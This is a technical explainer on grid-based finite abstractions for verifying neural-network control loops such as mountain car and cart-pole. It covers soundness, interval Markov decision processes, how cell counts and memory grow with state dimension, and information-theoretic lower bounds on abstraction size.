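# Grid-based abstraction of neural control loops: how the cell count grows with state dimension

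## How a continuous control loop is turned into a finite model

A control loop, such as cruise control in a car, repeatedly measures the state of a system, computes an action from the measurement and applies it. In a growing number of loops, a trained neural network, called a neural controller, takes in numbers that describe the state and outputs an action such as a torque or an acceleration. Before anyone relies on a neural controller, it would be good to have a proof that the loop behaves as intended, for instance that a car never hits the car in front from any starting state within an agreed range. Simulation cannot provide this proof, because each simulation tests one starting state and there are infinitely many.

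Grid-based abstraction is one way to turn a continuous control loop into a finite model. It divides the space of possible states into finitely many regions, called cells, and computes which cells the system can reach in one step from each cell. A program then checks every path through the finite model. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) describes more than two decades of work on such methods and reports a consensus that they scale badly. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and published cases that involve neural networks seldom have more than about five state variables.

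### The loop, and four standard tasks

The state x is a list of n real numbers that describes the system at one instant, and n is called the state dimension. The state one step later is x'. The loop is x' = f(x, u) with u = π(x), where f is the physics, π is the network and u is the action. The network is fixed after training, so the whole loop is a single function from states to states.

Physical systems move in continuous time, so a discrete-time model needs a rule for stepping from one state to the next. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. The discrete-time version of each problem uses Euler's rule, which sets the next state to the present state plus its rate of change times a short interval Δt. A proof about this discrete-time system does not cover what happens between steps or the error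 in Euler's rule.

Sometimes no equations for f are available. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) study systems in which f is itself a neural network, trained on recorded data to predict the next state. Their models have a separate network for each available action, and an action may stand for a whole feedback controller, which can be another network.

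Four tasks recur in this literature. Most come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. Gymnasium, a software library of test problems for that field, has standard versions of three of the four tasks.

- Pendulum (n = 2). A motor at the pivot applies a limited torque to swing a pole upright and hold it there. The state variables are the angle and the angular velocity, although in Gymnasium's *Pendulum* the network receives the cosine and sine of the angle in place of the angle, and so three numbers for two state variables.
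- Mountain car (n = 2). A car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to reach the top. The state variables are position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07, and in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* the controller can push left, push right or do nothing.
- Adaptive cruise control (n = 6 in the competition's version). A following car has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead by choosing its own acceleration. The state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car.
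- Cart-pole (n = 4). A cart moves left and right along a track to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* an attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre.

Benchmarks with the same name can differ, so a claim that a method handles "cruise control" means little without n and the exact task. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses a cruise control task with four variables, the positions and speeds of the two cars. Because the lead car holds a constant 28 metres per second, the gap between the cars and the follower's speed are enough to decide whether a crash happens. That reduces the state to two variables, compared with six in the competition's version. The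 mountain car task also varies, and in *Verisig* (2018) the network outputs a continuous acceleration instead of one of three choices.

### Building the model

A finite model is useful because a computer can search all of it. A program called a model checker follows every path through the model and either confirms a given property or returns a path that violates it. The property can be more complex than "never enter this region". In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026), for example, a simple vehicle must stay in bounds and at least 5 units from an obstacle until it comes within 8 units of a goal. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) credits abstraction with this flexibility, but calls it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model represents the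 environment faithfully. The construction that Peper and colleagues teach avoids part of that objection, because their finite model need not be faithful as long as it includes everything the real system can do.

A grid can cover only a bounded region. In the mountain car task, this is the rectangle of allowed positions and velocities. In cart-pole, Gymnasium puts no limit on the two velocities, so whoever builds the model has to choose the region. Everything outside the region becomes a single extra state that the model can enter but never leave, and for a safety property that state counts as unsafe.

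The next step is to divide the state space into cells. With 100 equal intervals on each axis, the mountain car has 10,000 rectangular cells, each 0.018 wide in position and 0.0014 high in velocity. One of these cells covers positions from −0.498 to −0.480 and velocities from 0 to 0.0014.

The network computes a score for each of the three actions and the controller takes the action with the highest score, so the task is to find every action that could score highest somewhere in the cell. Testing a few points is not enough, because the result has to hold for the whole cell. Bacci and Parker solve two optimisation problems per action, one for the maximum score and one for the minimum. The constraints reproduce the network's arithmetic exactly, with an integer variable for every neuron that may be on or off. Adams and colleagues instead compute two linear functions that bound the network's output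 from below and above throughout the cell. A linear function takes its extreme values at the corners, so checking the cell's 2ⁿ corners is enough.

Suppose the bounds show that the network pushes left throughout the cell. Gymnasium's equations then give

new velocity = velocity − 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3 · position)
new position = position + new velocity.

Over the whole cell, the new velocity lies between about −0.0013 and 0.0002, and the new position between about −0.4993 and −0.4798. These two ranges form a box that contains every possible next state. The box overlaps three position intervals and two velocity intervals, so the model has transitions from this cell to six cells. If the bounds had left two actions possible, the model would need transitions to every cell that either action can reach.

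Two of the six transitions are spurious, meaning that the finite model allows them but the real system cannot make them. The new position is the old one plus the new velocity, so the car cannot move into the interval on its left when its new velocity is positive, or into the one on its right when its new velocity is negative. The box includes both moves because it doesn't capture this link between position and velocity. A set like this box, which contains all the true successors and usually some false ones, is called an over-approximation. Peper and colleagues also describe a version that uses slanted polytopes instead of boxes. The polytopes follow the true set more closely but take longer to test against the grid.

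Bounding the controller and the physics separately loses information in the same way. Let x' = x + u and let the controller compute u = −x/2. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the action lies between −0.3 and −0.2. Adding the two ranges as if they were independent puts x' between 0.1 and 0.4, but the true range is 0.2 to 0.3.

The last step before model checking is to label each cell. Peper and colleagues label a cell safe only if every point in it is safe, so a cell that straddles the edge of an obstacle is unsafe. They label a cell as part of the goal only if it lies wholly inside the goal.

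### Soundness

Peper and colleagues call the finite model sound when the cells cover the whole region, the initial cells cover all the initial states, and every cell has enough transitions. The last condition means that for every cell C, the set f(C) of true next states lies inside the union of the cells to which C has a transition. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer state as a theorem that, for every run of the real system, of any length, a sound model has a path of cells that contains the run step by step. This follows by induction, because the starting state lies in some cell, and whenever the current state lies in a cell on the path, the next state lies in one of that cell's successors.

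If no path of the model enters an unsafe cell, no real run does either, so a safety proof for the model also holds for the control loop. But a path that enters an unsafe cell may not match any real run, so a failed check shows that the loop is unsafe only if someone finds a starting state from which a real run reaches an unsafe cell.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out that a partition with a single cell is a valid abstraction, but it gives the entire space as the answer to every question. Spurious transitions also make a model less informative, though to a lesser degree. In a pendulum example from *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), the pole's angle should stay within 90° of upright. The computed successors of one cell wrongly include a cell with negative angular velocity, so the property fails on the model.

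One can avoid spurious transitions by drawing random states, applying f, and recording which cell leads to which. Every transition found this way is real, but sampling can miss real transitions, and the model is then no longer sound. Peper and colleagues offer a statistical certificate for this case. In their worked example, with 1,000 equal cells and 10,000 samples, they conclude with 95% confidence that the unseen transitions have a total probability below 0.1, and hence that the model contains every transition of probability at least 0.1. The second conclusion is trivial, because under uniform sampling a state falls in any given cell with probability 0.001, so no single transition can be more probable than that. The bound on the total is useful but much weaker than soundness.

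### A model small enough to check by hand

The example system is x' = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, divided into five equal cells. Squaring is increasing on this interval, so a cell's exact next states run from the square of its left end to the square of its right end. The table also includes a cruder method for comparison, which Peper and colleagues attribute to the tool SCOTS. It applies the map to the cell's centre and adds a margin based on the map's maximum slope. The slope of x² is at most 2 on this interval and a cell extends 0.1 to either side of its centre, so the margin is 0.2.

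| Cell | Exact next states | Successors | Centre plus margin | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0 to 0.2) | 0 to 0.04 | 1 | 0 to 0.21 | 1, 2 |
| 2 (0.2 to 0.4) | 0.04 to 0.16 | 1 | 0 to 0.29 | 1, 2 |
| 3 (0.4 to 0.6) | 0.16 to 0.36 | 1, 2 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 (0.6 to 0.8) | 0.36 to 0.64 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.29 to 0.69 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 (0.8 to 1) | 0.64 to 1 | 4, 5 | 0.61 to 1 | 4, 5 |

The exact method gives nine transitions and the cruder one gives twelve. The three extra transitions (1 to 2, 2 to 2 and 3 to 3) are spurious. In both models, no transition leads into cell 5 from any other cell, which proves that a state below 0.8 never reaches 0.8. A state below 0.2 also stays below 0.2, but only the exact model proves this. The cruder model includes the transition from 1 to 2 because its computed range for cell 1 extends 0.01 past 0.2.

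Even with exact images, the finite model allows paths that no real run can follow. Every real run that starts in cell 4 reaches cell 1 within three steps. The slowest runs start just under 0.8 and pass through about 0.64 and 0.41 to 0.17. In the model, however, cell 4 has a transition to itself, which a path can repeat forever. The transition is genuine, since 0.79 goes to 0.624 and both lie in cell 4, but no real run can take it twice in a row. The model records only which cell the state is in, not its position within the cell, so it cannot rule out the repetition.

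Of the states that start in cell 4, those still there after one step lie between 0.6 and 0.64. After another step these have moved to between 0.36 and 0.41, outside cell 4, so no real run follows the path "4, 4, 4". Peper and colleagues describe the standard remedy, counterexample-guided refinement, which splits a cell on such a path and checks again. Splitting cell 4 at 0.64 removes its loop, because the upper part leads only to the lower part and cell 3, and the lower part leads only to cells 2 and 3. The resulting six-cell model is enough to prove that every run from the old cell 4 reaches cell 1 within four steps, though the true maximum is three. Cell 5 also has a loop, which no amount of splitting can remove because the state 1 stays at 1 forever.

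### Adding noise

Many systems are noisy. Under the Gaussian noise that Adams and colleagues assume, every cell is reachable with at least a tiny probability, so the finite model must describe how likely each transition is. That probability depends on where the state lies within its current cell, so the model gives each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single number. A model of this kind, with a finite set of states and actions, is called an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). For a fixed controller there are no actions left to choose, and the IMDP reduces to an interval Markov chain, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes.

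Adams and colleagues compute the limits as follows. They rescale the coordinates so that the noise is independent in each and has standard deviation 1. If z is the noise-free next value of one coordinate and the target cell runs from a to b, the probability of landing between a and b is

½ [erf((z − a)/√2) − erf((z − b)/√2)],

where erf is the error function from statistics. The probability for the whole cell is the product of n such factors. Each factor is largest when z is as near as possible to the middle of the target interval, and smallest when z is as far from it as possible. Once a box around the noise-free next states is available, the two limits therefore take only a couple of evaluations per pair of cells.

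With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to x' = x², the move from cell 3 to cell 2 has a range of probabilities, because the noise-free next state can lie anywhere between 0.16 and 0.36. The probability of landing in cell 2 is 0.68 when the noise-free next state is 0.3, the middle of the cell, and 0.34 when it is 0.16, so the interval for this transition is [0.34, 0.68]. With the cruder range from the table, 0.05 to 0.45, the lower limit drops to 0.07. Loose ranges, which add false transitions to a noise-free model, therefore widen the intervals of an IMDP. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds its model from sampled data, and there the enlarged sets also add transitions that never occur in the samples, with intervals that begin at zero.

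Solving the model means computing the probability of success from each cell, step by step. A cell's value for a horizon of k steps is the average of its successors' values for k − 1 steps, weighted by the transition probabilities. Each of these probabilities is known only to lie within an interval. The least favourable probabilities that fit the intervals and sum to 1 give a lower bound on the probability of success, and the most favourable give an upper bound. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), the choice of probabilities can differ each time the same cell is visited. There may be no real system that behaves that badly, so the bounds are conservative but still correct.

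Adams and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between the two bounds for every starting state in the cell. If the required success probability is 0.95, a cell passes if its lower bound is at least 0.95, fails if its upper bound is below 0.95, and is otherwise undecided. Unlike a failed check on a noise-free model, a failure here means that the real system misses the requirement, because the upper bound holds for that system too. The gap between the bounds comes from the cell size and the looseness of the linear functions that bound the network. If the bounds are 0 and 1, they are correct but useless, or vacuous.

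Bacci and Parker instead compute only an upper bound on the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps. Their network picks its actions at random, so the intervals come from the range of action probabilities within a cell, not from noise in the physics. They also split each cell into parts and assume the state is in whichever part makes failure most likely. A real state may be in a harmless part, so the computed value can exceed the true risk even with the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. A small value therefore guarantees that the risk is low, but a large one may be due to either a bad controller or a coarse model.

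## Counting cells, transitions and memory

The numbers of cells, successors per cell and stored probabilities all grow exponentially with the state dimension, as does the running time, but each has a different base. A model with a manageable number of cells can still be far too big to store.

### Cells

Dividing each of the n axes into κ equal intervals gives κⁿ cells. With κ = 20, the pendulum has 400 cells, cart-pole has 160,000 and the competition's six-variable cruise control has 64 million.

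This count is for a uniform grid, and some problems need far fewer cells. Suppose the system is n independent copies of the earlier map x' = x², and the task is to prove that the first copy never goes from below 0.8 to 0.8 or above. Two cells are enough for any n, one on each side of 0.8 on the first axis, whereas a grid with 20 intervals per axis uses 20ⁿ. A grid's cell count doesn't rule out a smaller abstraction, so showing that every accurate abstraction for some task must be large would take a separate proof.

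### Successors

Suppose there is no noise and one step stretches a cell by a factor L along each axis. The image is then L cell widths long on each axis, so it crosses at most ⌈L⌉ (L rounded up) grid boundaries per axis and touches at most (⌈L⌉ + 1)ⁿ cells. Even an image the same size as the cell can overlap two intervals per axis, giving 64 successors for n = 6. The bound does not depend on κ, because halving the cell width also halves the image width.

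Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017), in *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, proved a formula for the expected number of successors, assuming that the image lands at a random offset from the grid. The formula is a product over the axes, with one factor (image width + cell width) / cell width for each. With stretching factor L on every axis and no noise, this gives (L + 1)ⁿ. If the system runs in continuous time and distances grow at a rate of at most λ, then L = e^(λτ) for a time step τ.

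Peper and colleagues tested a linear system with two variables that can be used to check the formulas. The bounding box of a cell's image is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 cells wide on each axis, so the formulas predict 2.1² = 4.41 successors on average and at most 3² = 9. On a 100 × 100 grid, they counted 4.07 on average and a maximum of 9.

The mountain car's cells averaged 4.64 successors, but one had 80. The likely cause is the wall at the left end of the track, which stops the car. A cell near the wall can contain some states from which the car keeps its speed and others from which its velocity drops to zero, so a box around their successors spans dozens of velocity intervals. No finite L describes the stretching at such a jump. A neural controller that chooses among a few actions creates smaller jumps wherever its choice changes within a cell.

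Disturbances make the number of successors per cell depend on κ. If a bounded disturbance can shift the next state over a range w, as a fraction of the axis, each factor becomes L + 1 + wκ. With n = 4, L = 1 and w = 0.05, a grid with κ = 20 has 3⁴ = 81 successors per cell on average, and one with κ = 200 has 12⁴ = 20,736. Gaussian noise is the extreme case, giving every cell κⁿ successors.

The shape of the cells also affects the number of transitions. For a point mass whose position changes by velocity × τ in each step, with cells of width a in position and b in velocity, the formula gives 2(2 + τb/a) successors. That is 6 when τb = a and 12 when τb = 4a, even if the cells have the same area. Weber and colleagues use their formula to choose the cell proportions that minimize the predicted number of transitions for a given volume.

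### Memory

A flat IMDP stores a lower and an upper limit for every combination of starting cell, action and target cell. With |A| actions that makes

2 · κⁿ · κⁿ · |A| = 2κ²ⁿ|A| numbers.

The table shows the results for κ = 20, one action (all a fixed controller needs) and 8 bytes per number. For comparison, it also gives the number of transitions in a noise-free model with L = 2.

| n | Cells | Successors per cell, at most (no noise) | Transitions, at most (no noise) | Flat IMDP memory |
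|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 9 | 3,600 | 2.6 MB |
| 3 | 8,000 | 27 | 216,000 | 1.0 GB |
| 4 | 160,000 | 81 | 13 million | 410 GB |
| 6 | 64 million | 729 | 47 billion | 66,000 TB |

Each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by 20 and the memory for the flat model by 400. A computer that can barely hold the flat model of a system with n variables could hold a plain list of the cells for a system with about 2n variables. So a method that runs out of memory at four variables may still have enough memory to list the cells.

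In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025) did the same calculation for two linear systems with only 8 intervals per axis. The flat model would need about 1.1 TB with six variables and 70.4 TB with seven.

These figures are for dense storage, which reserves space for every pair of cells. Sparse storage keeps only the entries that are not zero. Under Gaussian noise no probability is exactly zero, but many of the computed ones are, because the two erf values in the formula for a transition agree to all 16 digits once the target is more than about eight standard deviations away. (A strictly sound program would round the upper limit up instead of letting it vanish.)

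The savings from sparse storage are large. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reports the sparse sizes of flat IMDPs for the first four benchmarks in the table below. The other three sparse sizes come from Mathiesen and colleagues, who ran the flat method of Adams and colleagues on a machine with 200 GB of memory. The dense figures come from the formula above, using each benchmark's number of actions.

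| System | n | Cells | Equivalent cells per axis | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 200 | 77 GB | 0.16 GB |
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,000 | 500 | 3.0 TB | 0.37 GB |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 50 | 2.3 TB | 6.2 GB |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | 30 | 94 TB | 80 GB |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 192,000 | 21 | 1.2 TB | 1.6 GB |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 8 | 1.1 TB | out of memory |
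| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 8 | 70 TB | stopped after 24 hours |

Sparse storage replaces one of the two factors κⁿ with the number of successors, and that number still grows with n. Dividing the sparse model sizes from Nazeri and colleagues by the number of cell-action pairs gives 0.5 kB per pair for the mountain car, 1.4 kB for the pendulum, 5.5 kB for the unicycle and 11 kB for the planar robot. The saving also depends on the noise. The mountain car's noise is tiny compared with its cells, so a grid of 250,000 cells takes less than half a gigabyte. If the noise is independent across coordinates, product-form storage takes even less memory because it keeps one set of intervals per coordinate.

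### Equivalent cells per axis

The fourth column of the table gives the n-th root of the number of cells, which is the κ of a uniform grid with the same total, so that partitions of different dimension can be compared. The seven-variable linear system has 50 times as many cells as the pendulum, but its grid has 8 intervals per axis compared with the pendulum's 200. On an axis for speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second, 8 intervals would give cells 5 metres per second wide.

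Down the table, the resolution falls from hundreds of intervals per axis to 8, while the total number of cells stays between 40,000 and about 2 million. A claim that a method "scales to seven dimensions" should therefore include the resolution. The coarse grid was still enough for the task here, since Mathiesen and colleagues, using product-form storage, proved average safety probabilities above 0.95 over 10 steps for both linear systems.

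The measure is an average, so it does not show how a grid divides its cells between the axes. For a partition made by adaptive refinement, it can differ greatly from the size of the smallest cells.

### Time

The time to build the model is roughly

κⁿ × |A| × (cost of bounding the network on one cell + number of successors).

For a fixed controller, |A| counts only the actions the network might choose in the cell, usually one. The second term assumes the program finds the successors by arithmetic. On a uniform grid, dividing the corners of the image box by the cell width gives the range of successor intervals. The basic procedure in Peper and colleagues' tutorial instead tests the box against every cell of the grid, or 26 billion tests at κ = 20 and n = 4.

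Either term can dominate. Mathiesen and colleagues timed the flat method on cart-pole, using a neural network to model the dynamics. Building the model took 42,326 seconds, or 0.11 seconds for each of the 384,000 pairs of cell and action. Their own product-form method built a model on the same grid in 236 seconds, or 0.6 milliseconds per pair. Both methods have to bound the network, so computing the probability intervals for successors presumably took nearly all of the flat method's 12 hours.

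In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) were limited by the time needed to verify each cell, and the state dimension had little to do with it. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network generates a small image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, so the state has only two variables, and a 128 × 128 grid has 16,384 cells. In each cell they approximated the combined network by a linear function and used existing verification tools to try to confirm a bound on the approximation error. The tools gave no answer for about 80% of the cells, even though one of them had up to 12 hours per cell. At that limit, checking all the cells one after another could take 22 years. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect the difficulty arises because the tools normally check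 conditions on a network's output alone, while this condition relates the output to the input.

Once the model is built, the network is no longer needed. Solving an IMDP then takes one pass through all the stored transitions for each step of the horizon.

### What fixes κ

All of these counts are for a given κ, but in practice the task determines κ. Since the number of cells is κⁿ, doubling κ multiplies it by 4 for two variables and by 64 for six.

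The cell count depends partly on the accuracy wanted. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) notes that smaller cells reduce the approximation error. Mathiesen and colleagues measured how quickly on a two-variable car parking task, using the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success over 100 steps. With κ intervals per axis, the gap was 0.0204 for κ = 50, 0.0107 for 100, 0.0028 for 300 and 0.0014 for 600. It is roughly 1/κ, so halving the gap means doubling κ.

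The horizon matters because errors build up. Let W be the width, in cells, of the set of places where the finite model allows the system to be along one axis. At the start W = 1. Each step stretches the set by L, and because the model works in whole cells, it also rounds the set outwards, which adds one cell on average. After k steps

W = 1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ,

and the true width is only Lᵏ. After 10 steps W is about 2 for L = 0.5, 11 for L = 1, 18.5 for L = 1.1 and 2,047 for L = 2.

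This has to fit inside the safety margin. If real runs stay at least m from the unsafe region, as a fraction of the axis, then a κ of about W/m is enough. For a margin of one twentieth of the axis and 10 steps, κ is 40 for L = 0.5, 220 for L = 1 and 371 for L = 1.1. With four variables, that means 2.6 million, 2.3 billion and 19 billion cells. The estimate is rough because it treats each axis alone and L as constant, but the required grid size depends heavily on whether the loop pulls neighbouring states together. If it does, W never exceeds 1/(1 − L) and the same grid works for any horizon. If L is 1 or above, W keeps growing with the horizon, so any fixed κ eventually becomes too small.

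A narrow passage sets a minimum κ even if the dynamics are ignored. A gap of width m is certain to contain a whole cell, and therefore a safe one, only if the cells are no wider than m/2. Alignment with the grid also matters. In the car parking task, the error rose slightly at some finer grid sizes, which Mathiesen and colleagues attributed to target and obstacle edges that did not line up with the grid.

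### Short time steps and self-loops

A shorter time step makes the finite model worse, even though a controller that acts more often usually controls better. The model rounds outwards at every step, so covering the same ten seconds with ten times as many steps means rounding ten times as often, while the system moves only a tenth as far between roundings.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured this on the taxiing aircraft by keeping the grid fixed and changing how often the controller acts. They report the share of cells from which the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway.

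| Controller frequency | 1 Hz | 2 Hz | 10 Hz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified share of cells | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% |

At 5 metres per second with a heading error of 5°, the aircraft drifts 0.44 metres sideways in a second. The grid's cells are at least 0.16 metres wide, so the aircraft crosses two or three cells in a step at 1 Hz but less than 3% of one in a step at 100 Hz. For a controller that acts continuously, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used a reachability tool to follow the motion under the linear approximation, rounding only at the end of each analysis step. This brought the share back to 84%, or 83% after they widened the error bounds by a tenth. All these percentages rely on network bounds that the tools mostly could not confirm, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

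When the system moves less than a cell width per step, some states in a cell are still in that cell one step later, so the model must include a self-loop like that of cell 4 in the x' = x² example. A vehicle that travels at 1 metre per second through cells 1 metre long, with a controller that acts ten times a second, leaves every cell within about ten steps, but the finite model can stay in one forever. The self-loop doesn't affect a proof that something never happens, but it prevents a proof that something eventually happens, such as the car reaching the top of the hill, because the endless loop is a counterexample. In an IMDP, if the probability of staying may be as high as 1, the worst case is to stay at every step, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal is 0.

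Peper and colleagues found these self-loops in 65.7% of the mountain car's cells with 20 intervals per axis and in 3.7% with 100. They also estimated which cells the car really reaches the top from. Using the model, they could prove that it does so for 8.1% of those cells on the coarse grid and 83.6% on the fine one.

One remedy, from Peper and colleagues, is to delete a self-loop once they can certify that no run stays in the cell forever. They start with the whole cell, compute a box around its next states, keep only the part of the box inside the cell, and repeat with that part. If nothing is left after some round, every run must leave. In the x' = x² example, the cell from 0.6 to 0.8 passes after two rounds. On the mountain car's fine grid, this method cut the share of cells with loops to 0.4% and raised the proved share to 89.5%. However, the edited model can leave a cell too early.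 A run from 0.79 spends two steps in its cell, but the edited model has to leave after one. The order of the cells is still right, so proofs of "never" and "eventually" remain valid, but a proof of "within ten steps" may not.

They also offer a certificate based on sampling. If 469 random starting states all leave the cell within 50 steps, then with 99% confidence at least 99% of the cell does so. Some states may still never leave. In the x' = x² example, the state 1 stays where it is for ever, but a random state between 0.8 and 1 will practically always leave that cell within 50 steps. Relying on the certificate would mean deleting a loop that a real run follows for ever, and the model could then be used to "prove" that every run ends up near 0.

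The other remedy is counterexample-guided refinement, the cell splitting that removed the loop of cell 4 in the x' = x² example. For the mountain car, Peper and colleagues began with 400 cells and ended with about 6,500, as many as a uniform grid with 81 intervals per axis. The proved share rose from 8.1% to 43%, and building the model took 77 minutes. The uniform grid with 100 intervals per axis did better and took 0.2 seconds. This is partly because a piece of a cell keeps its own loop until it is narrower than the distance covered in one step, so when steps are short, splitting tends to produce a fine grid anyway.

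One can also lengthen the time step. In *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control*, Janssens, Banse and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two short steps lead to 12 possible cells, three of which overlap an obstacle, while one step of twice the length leads to only 4, all of them clear. The controller cannot change its action during a step, so they let the model mix short and long steps. They are designing a new controller and can choose the step length, whereas a trained network already has a set control period. A program can still treat several periods as one step, but for each cell it must then bound the network's output several times in a row, over a set of states that may grow each time.

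## Lower bounds: must every accurate abstraction be large?

The κⁿ count is for uniform grids, and a better partition might need far fewer cells. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer note that decades of research had produced no formal result on how an abstraction's accuracy trades off against its size. In December 2025 they proved one. For a given system and number of cells, their theorem gives a lower bound on the average error of any abstraction, whatever the shape of its cells.

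### Abstraction as compression

The theorem comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. An encoder replaces each message with one of finitely many code words, and a decoder turns the code word into an approximation of the message. The rate is the logarithm of the number of code words, and the distortion measures how far the decoded message is from the original.

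Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treat a real run of the system, a list of l successive states, as the message. The code word is the cell that contains the starting state, so with N cells the rate is log N. The decoder is the finite model, which returns the set of all runs it allows from that cell. The distortion is the squared distance from the real run to the farthest run in that set, divided by l. They use the farthest run because a verifier has to account for the worst run in the model. They average the distortion over starting states, which they usually take to be equally likely.

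In the earlier example x' = x² with five cells, the two-state run from 0.7 is (0.7, 0.49). Since 0.7 lies in cell 4, which leads to cells 2, 3 and 4, the model allows any first state between 0.6 and 0.8 and any second state between 0.2 and 0.8. The farthest allowed run is (0.6, 0.8), at a squared distance of 0.106, so the distortion is 0.053.

### The two terms of the bound

In the example, the smallest ball around the set that the model returns has centre (0.7, 0.5) and squared radius 0.1. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove that the squared distance from the real run to the farthest run in the set is at least the squared distance from the real run to the centre plus the squared radius. In the example, this sum is 0.0001 + 0.1, just under the true value of 0.106. They then bound the average of each term separately.

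The distance to the centre is a compression error. Each real run is replaced by one of at most N centres, and a version of Shannon's lower bound limits how small this error can be for any choice of centres. The radius also has a lower bound because the N balls must cover all the real runs. The starting state determines the whole run, so the real runs form an n-dimensional surface in a space of n·l dimensions, and N balls cannot cover this surface if they are all small.

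With N cells, the result is

average distortion ≥ (n/2l) · [e^(h − n/2) / (N·c·Γ(1 + n/2))]^(2/n) + (1/l) · [e^(h∞) / (N·c)]^(2/n).

Here c is a constant such that a ball of radius δ contains at most cδⁿ of the surface, and Γ extends the factorial, so that Γ(1 + n/2) = (n/2)! for even n. The entropy h measures how spread out the runs are. If the starting states are uniform over a region of volume 1, h is the average logarithm of the factor by which the dynamics stretch the surface, and h∞ is the smallest value of that logarithm. (The theorem's second term has a free parameter, and this is the form it takes at one end of the parameter's range.)

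Both terms shrink as N^(−2/n). Halving the typical distance divides the distortion by 4, and so it takes 2ⁿ times as many cells.

### Numbers for two, four and six variables

The simplest system to put into the formula is one that never moves, x' = x, with each variable between 0 and 1. The run length then cancels out, and for a distortion D the bound becomes

N ≥ (C/D)^(n/2), with C = n/(2πe) + v^(−2/n),

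where v is the volume of the n-dimensional ball of radius 1. C is 0.435 for n = 2, 0.684 for n = 4 and 0.930 for n = 6. A uniform grid with κ intervals per axis has an average distortion of 7n/(12κ²) on this system, so the two are easy to compare. The table uses D = 0.01, which means that the model's worst run is typically about a tenth of an axis length away from the real one.

| n | Cells, lower bound | Equivalent cells per axis | Cells, uniform grid | Intervals per axis |
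|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 6.6 | 121 | 11 |
| 4 | 4,700 | 8.3 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 6 | 804,000 | 9.6 | 47 million | 19 |

With six variables and a distance of 0.1, this system needs at least 804,000 cells, whatever their shape. The grid uses about 60 times as many, so better-shaped cells could reduce the count by at most that factor. Tightening the distance to 0.01 multiplies the bound by a million, to about 800 billion.

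Part of the growth comes from holding the tolerance D fixed. The squared distance adds up over the variables, so each axis has to be more accurate as n rises. If D grows in proportion to n instead, the bound starts from the same 44 cells and reaches about 1,200 for n = 4 and 30,000 for n = 6. The growth is still exponential, with a base between 5 and 7.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also derive a simplified bound that needs no entropies, only the largest slope L of the dynamics or, for a piecewise affine system, the number of pieces M. (An affine function is a linear one plus a constant.) With starting states uniform on the unit cube, it is

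N ≥ (kC/D)^(n/2),

where k is (1 − L²)/l if L is below 1, 1/l² if L = 1, and (L² − 1)/(l·L^(2l)) if L is above 1. For M affine pieces, k is 1/l and the whole expression is divided by M^l. From this they conclude that for any system and any finite run length, the number of cells needed for a prescribed distortion grows exponentially with n.

The simplified bound is much weaker. For x' = x, which has a single affine piece, it gives only 5, 47 and 804 cells over runs of ten states. For a neural controller it can become trivial. If the closed loop has 100 affine pieces, a modest number for a network, the bound over ten states is divided by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, and falls below one cell unless D is extremely small.

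### How close the bound comes

Checking whether the full theorem is tight requires a system whose best abstraction is known. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer use the doubling map on the interval from 0 to 1, which doubles the state x and drops the whole-number part. The map is chaotic, since each step doubles the gap between neighbouring states. Runs of l states form 2^(l−1) line segments of equal length, and the best cover cuts each segment into k equal parts. A uniform grid with k·2^(l−1) cells achieves the same distortion, so it is optimal in this case.

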